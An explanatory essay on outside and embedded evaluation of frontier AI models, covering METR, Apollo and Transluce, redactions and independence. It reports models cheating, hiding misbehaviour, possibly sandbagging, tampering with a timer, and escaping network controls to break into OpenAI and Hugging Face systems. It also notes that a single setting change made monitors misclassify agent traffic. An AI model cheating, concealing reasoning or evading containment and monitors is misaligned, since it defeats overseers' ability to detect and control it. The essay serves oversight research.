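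METR could read some of that reasoning when it tested GPT-5. According to OpenAI's summary, METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, strategically deceive them about its abilities, or copy itself and operate beyond anyone's control. METR expected these conclusions to hold for a somewhat better model, provided it improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3.

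Part of the evidence was that GPT-5 never succeeded on at least seven tasks where METR was confident the failures were real. Another AI model also read 789 runs for METR and found no clear sign of sandbagging. By the rule of three, 789 clean runs would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.4%, but only if that model never missed a case. If it caught half, the limit would be about 0.8%, and if GPT-5 could fool it completely, the runs would set no limit. People who read the runs noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

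The rest of the case came from OpenAI. For example, the company stated that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the set of questions OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" and cites it as a reason for greater confidence in the results. Nobody can verify such statements by querying the model, so METR had to rely on OpenAI's word. METR used the same mix of evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It projected its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and still found low risk, but couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend.

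Testers can get completely different results depending on which version of a model they receive. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, also tested GPT-5. The version with safeguards refused every prompt in its agent tests and long-form tests. A "helpful-only" version, without the refusals, did substantially better than experienced people in the agent tests.

Even the helpful-only version did not give a reliable upper bound on the model's capabilities. It scored 42.9% on a set of questions about human pathogens, while the ordinary version scored 53.7%, and refusals were rare or absent in those tests. OpenAI had produced the two versions 13 days apart, so they may have differed in more than how often they refused.

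METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint and raw reasoning but still did not get a usable estimate of the model's time horizon. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

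| METR's treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Although METR had good access and ran its own tests, it based this conclusion largely on an extrapolation of the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

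METR mostly tested what the model could do, not whether it was inclined to do harm. It learned that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, partly from incidents that OpenAI had found and shared. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these, because a company that notices such problems would probably notice worse ones. But if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle the question, which requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

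### Reviewing the company's argument

METR has also reviewed risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger. While a tester gives a model tasks and records what it does, a reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the company's claims. The reviewer can therefore examine things that no query would reveal, such as how the company trained the model or worded a staff survey, and can find that a conclusion is probably true but poorly supported. But most of the evidence comes from the company.

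METR began its first such review in August 2025. It covered the "sabotage risk" of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic provided over about ten weeks, including the unredacted report, a draft of an internal team's critique, sample data from alignment tests (tests of whether a model has harmful aims), and answers to an assurance checklist like the one for GPT-5.

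Anthropic argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic was too confident about hidden reasoning. Keeping quiet about a bad motive may not be a complex task. A model could learn in training never to write such thoughts down, and its written reasoning would then look harmless whatever its motives were.

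This made it important to know whether training had pushed Opus 4 to produce harmless-looking reasoning. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is a strong argument for reviews, because nobody testing the model through an API could have found the mistake. It also shows that a company's answers can be wrong without intent to deceive, which is a reason for caution about the similar assurances behind the GPT-5 evaluation.

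METR had limited means of checking the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had conducted only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from one model to another.

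In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had doubts about Anthropic's alignment tests, because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

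METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The review shows that the survey could establish little. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

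Five of the 16 survey participants had initially chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could correct overestimates of risk but not underestimates. The survey also described its purpose as ruling the higher risk level "out or in", and the table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards lower estimates.

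METR also objected to Anthropic's argument itself, which ruled out only the full automation of research. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous.

METR judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a key field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data that strengthened its case, but METR still needed the outside evidence. Some of that evidence came from months of public use, so it can't have been available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

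### Whether the last version is too late to test

Some evaluators think that testing the final version just before release is also too late. METR argued in its GPT-5 evaluation that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI's staff could use the model and thieves could steal its weights before release.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a different reason. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is concerned with "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. It argues that testers would miss a scheming model only if the model chose carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning was hard to understand. Training may produce both conditions, so testers might detect a motive in an earlier checkpoint that they would miss in the final one.

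Developers could cause this without meaning to. If they notice alarming written reasoning halfway through training, they might add examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after enough rounds it becomes hard to distinguish from directly training the model to make its reasoning look good. A tester who receives only the final checkpoint can't tell how many rounds there were.

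Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run as well. They could do this in three ways:

- testing intermediate checkpoints
- inspecting the training data and the tasks the model practised on
- reviewing a log of problems the developer noticed and how it responded

The company could start without revealing any training data by running an outsider's tests on its own checkpoints and returning the results. These assessments would happen during training, so they shouldn't delay a release. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice on which to try the methods. Apollo intends to offer these assessments, so it has an interest in companies adopting them.

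An incident in July 2026 supported the more basic point that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests when its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the activity mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, with reduced safeguards.

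Soon after the incident, Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, as writing that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Brundage and colleagues had similarly argued in January that audits should also cover models a company uses only internally. The incident is good evidence for this, because outsiders who test only the models a company is about to release will never see a model like the one mainly responsible for it.

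It is weaker evidence for Apollo's particular remedy. Apollo defines a training-run assessment as an examination of the training that leads to a release, so a company could exclude an internal research model from this assessment too. The harm also occurred during a test, so testing earlier helps only if the tests are secure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, better isolation and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

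The incident also weakened some of the reassurance in METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR had cited OpenAI's internal monitoring as a positive sign. METR was right that OpenAI had detected some misbehaviour, but this didn't establish that OpenAI would stop a serious incident in time. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to devote far more computing power to monitoring models' reasoning so that it could intervene sooner.

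Testing the final version is still worthwhile because customers will use that version, and its abilities may differ from those of earlier ones, as the three extra tasks completed by GPT-4's launch version show. After testing OpenAI's o1 before its release, the American and British government institutes warned that an updated version might give different results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Some dangers also depend mainly on release. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon is much more dangerous once millions of people can use it, so a test may still be in time if it leads the company to add safeguards before release.

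Testers can also make up for some of the delay by leaving a margin, which means checking that a somewhat better model would still be safe. METR concluded this about GPT-5, which gave OpenAI information about its next model as well. This works only while models are well below the dangerous level and improve at a predictable rate. UK AISI suggests testing at intervals instead, including when a model in training exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks and after major updates.

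The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessors can offer independence, specialised expertise and a fresh view, particularly in classified areas where a company may lack the necessary data. It sees them as a complement to internal teams, who know their systems better. Apollo thinks such tests have largely become standard, although two years earlier it was unclear whether they would catch on.

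### Time, money and permission to publish

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they once had. Several groups often share one connection that limits the number of requests. Harder tests also cost more. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a more difficult version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

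Chan traces many of these problems to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". This pressure could affect which tests they propose or how they word a criticism, even if the company never asks for a change.

Companies can also control publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the May 2026 review, but allowed it to appear without redactions even though it found Anthropic's argument inadequate.

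These reports can show that something happened, such as o3 tampering with a timer or Anthropic correcting an answer. They are much weaker evidence of how often such things happen across the industry, because METR's partnership reports cover only two companies, both of which agreed to take part. A critical report that the company could have blocked is also more convincing than a reassuring one, which the company had no reason to block.

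A few terms in the agreements between companies and outside testers would make suppression easier to notice. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the risk report while the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed a veto. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR wants future agreements to allow the company redactions but no general right of veto.

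## Evaluators working inside the companies

The six-day investigation at OpenAI was the second embedded assessment of an AI company's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes the first, in which one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider with an API account could not have found it.

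The investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. They also had so many records of what the agents had done that they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The September pledges

After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic disclosed that its internal models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and in August NPR reported a similar case at Meta. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught such incidents.

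In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors who work inside banks. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

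Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is weaker than Altman's promise, because a company can work with an outside evaluator without showing it much.

On 18 September more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about what would make such arrangements credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

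- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company.
- Each company should bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, evidence and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure even when they make such findings.
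- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The letter allows companies to redact a report, but only for a limited time and to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

The GovAI paper followed three days later and asks for much the same access. It also says assessments should run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a published response from the company. A company that refuses a request for information should tell the evaluators why. The paper recommends starting with how companies monitor their own AI agents, what they allow those agents to do, and whether the models have harmful aims. Serious concerns that the company leaves unresolved should go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

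Some of the people asking for this access would benefit from it. The letter's signatories include the chief executive of Transluce, which has since become one of OpenAI's evaluators. The GovAI paper's case for embedding evaluators relies on two short pilots and on practice in other industries, such as nuclear power and banking. This evidence can show that embedded evaluators sometimes find serious flaws, but not how often they would miss them.

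### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR access similar to that of its own employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave them hardware and a place to work. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

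A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms of the two OpenAI assessors that have described theirs in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
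| Duration | Ongoing | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact sensitive information but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

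METR's work at OpenAI starts with a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards. METR can test checkpoints from that run, read records of the model's attempts and choose what to investigate. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of its findings.

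METR usually gets free use of the models but no payment, and the same terms applied to the assessment of Anthropic it published in November. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it takes no payment either, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI lets Transluce examine at least one model that it uses only internally, but doesn't let Transluce publish the results. This restriction could matter a great deal, because a model of this kind was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. The public won't learn from Transluce whether OpenAI's tests work on the kind of model that has already caused trouble. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

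The other restriction is that Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether some of the evidence about itself is published.

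Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most important result so far from this kind of access is METR's assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

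METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on METR's analytical choices. Others gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3.

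AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guesses it is about 80%. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

Outsiders would have struggled to reach this estimate, because it uses scores from models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and the old pace before and after it. It argues that the internal models' scores rule this out. The internal data also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

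Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so an estimate close to 2 is awkward. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. METR had the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

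In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

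Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but left out most of the company's doubt. Only someone who could compare the public statement with the internal version would have known this. Catching such differences may be one of the most useful things an embedded evaluator can do.

### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

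According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop progress from speeding up further, but the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check this finding. It may matter more than the estimate of twofold acceleration, since a doubling that soon levels off is much less alarming than one that keeps growing.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A rival would most want to read the details of what makes the company's research faster, and publishing them could speed up the development that METR is worried about. But the same document can contain both commercial secrets and damaging evidence, and readers can't tell whether the company chose its redactions fairly. They have to rely on METR, which promised to describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

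There are two reasons to trust METR's summary. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's description of its own progress, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were simply repeating the company's view. Mowshowitz also says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its members probably weren't just finding what they expected.

Even an honest summary can be wrong. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Another team might have arrived at a different figure from the same material. Nobody can repeat METR's assessment without Anthropic's permission. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees.

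Embedded access therefore informs the evaluator much more than the reader. METR has now seen a lot of the internal data that both it and the public previously lacked, while the public has METR's conclusion and a partial account of the reasons for it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

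This last rule could keep useful information from the assessors. The GovAI paper notes that employees may informally tell on-site evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management, though it lists this among the risks to a company's secrets. Employees are less likely to speak up if the company must hear about the conversation first.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

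The raw reasoning, training checkpoints and monitoring records OpenAI shares are far more than most outside testers have received, but less than an employee sees. Transluce, which negotiated its terms with OpenAI, says its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's pledge, which the company's announcement didn't mention.

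Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. That would make the autumn terms look like a first step towards keeping OpenAI's pledge, but it will be hard to argue that OpenAI kept the pledge if the next round has the same limits.

### From access to evidence

Even full access wouldn't guarantee useful findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

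The auditing experiments support this objection. Extra tools often failed to help an investigator who didn't know what to do with them, and the people looking for sandbagging flagged models that weren't doing it. Evaluators inside a company can have a similar problem on a larger scale, as when the team at OpenAI had more transcripts than it could read.

The best answer to the objection is what embedded evaluators have already found. METR discovered a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that the company hadn't known about, and its later comparison of the two August reports gave the public information that no test of a model could have provided. The GovAI paper also argues that people on site can follow up surprising results quickly and notice when a company's statements don't match what they observe. These examples are good but few, and nobody has measured how much a typical assessment would miss.

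Repeatability is a harder problem. An evaluator who stays in the company can repeat a test after the company fixes a flaw, which is one reason the GovAI paper gives for preferring continuous assessments, but other researchers still can't check the first result. The open letter's proposal to embed several organisations would help if two of them examined the same evidence separately. OpenAI has brought in four but gave them mostly different subjects, so they will cover more subjects but do little to check each other's conclusions.

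### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated employees of a company they audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also says that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

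Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic since then weaken the claim that METR can't criticise the company, but they don't answer the point about authority. A bank can't send its government examiners home because it dislikes a report, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can decline to invite them again. The comparison with a bank supervisor therefore fits METR's access much better than its authority.

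Money is a smaller worry for METR than access. METR received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. But it also uses the access and tokens that AI companies provide in its other research, and losing them would hurt METR even though it is well funded. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company. This kind of rule addresses the conflicts that are easiest to identify, but friendships and hopes of future access are much harder to regulate.

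Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but helping OpenAI improve its models is a different job from telling the public whether they are safe, so Goodfire's findings shouldn't count as the same kind of reassurance.

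### Protecting what evaluators see

Wider access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. An attacker who steals an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time, but the incidents show that people want to attack evaluators.

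The GovAI paper argues that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the company doesn't have to expose sensitive systems over the internet. It proposes several safeguards, most of which other industries already use:

- Evaluators work on the company's devices, in secure rooms, and can open only the systems that their assessment requires.
- The company logs what they do, can cut off their access quickly, and screens any material that leaves the building.
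- Evaluators go through background checks, sign confidentiality agreements and wait for a period before they can join a competitor.

Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. If evaluators had a similar rule, they could be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than ordinary employees, who may be free to move at once. This would matter especially for METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

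Some of these safeguards also give the company more control over the assessment. If it logs every file an evaluator opens, it knows what the evaluator suspects. If it approves each member of the team, as OpenAI does with Transluce, it could reject a capable critic and call it a security decision. The paper also mentions clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would bring back the veto that METR and the open letter's signatories want to remove.

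Companies also have legal reasons for caution. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An AI company that lets evaluators document its failures may likewise create evidence for a lawsuit against it. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out, which puts more open companies at a disadvantage. Laws that require audits reduce that disadvantage only if they also require companies to give auditors enough access.
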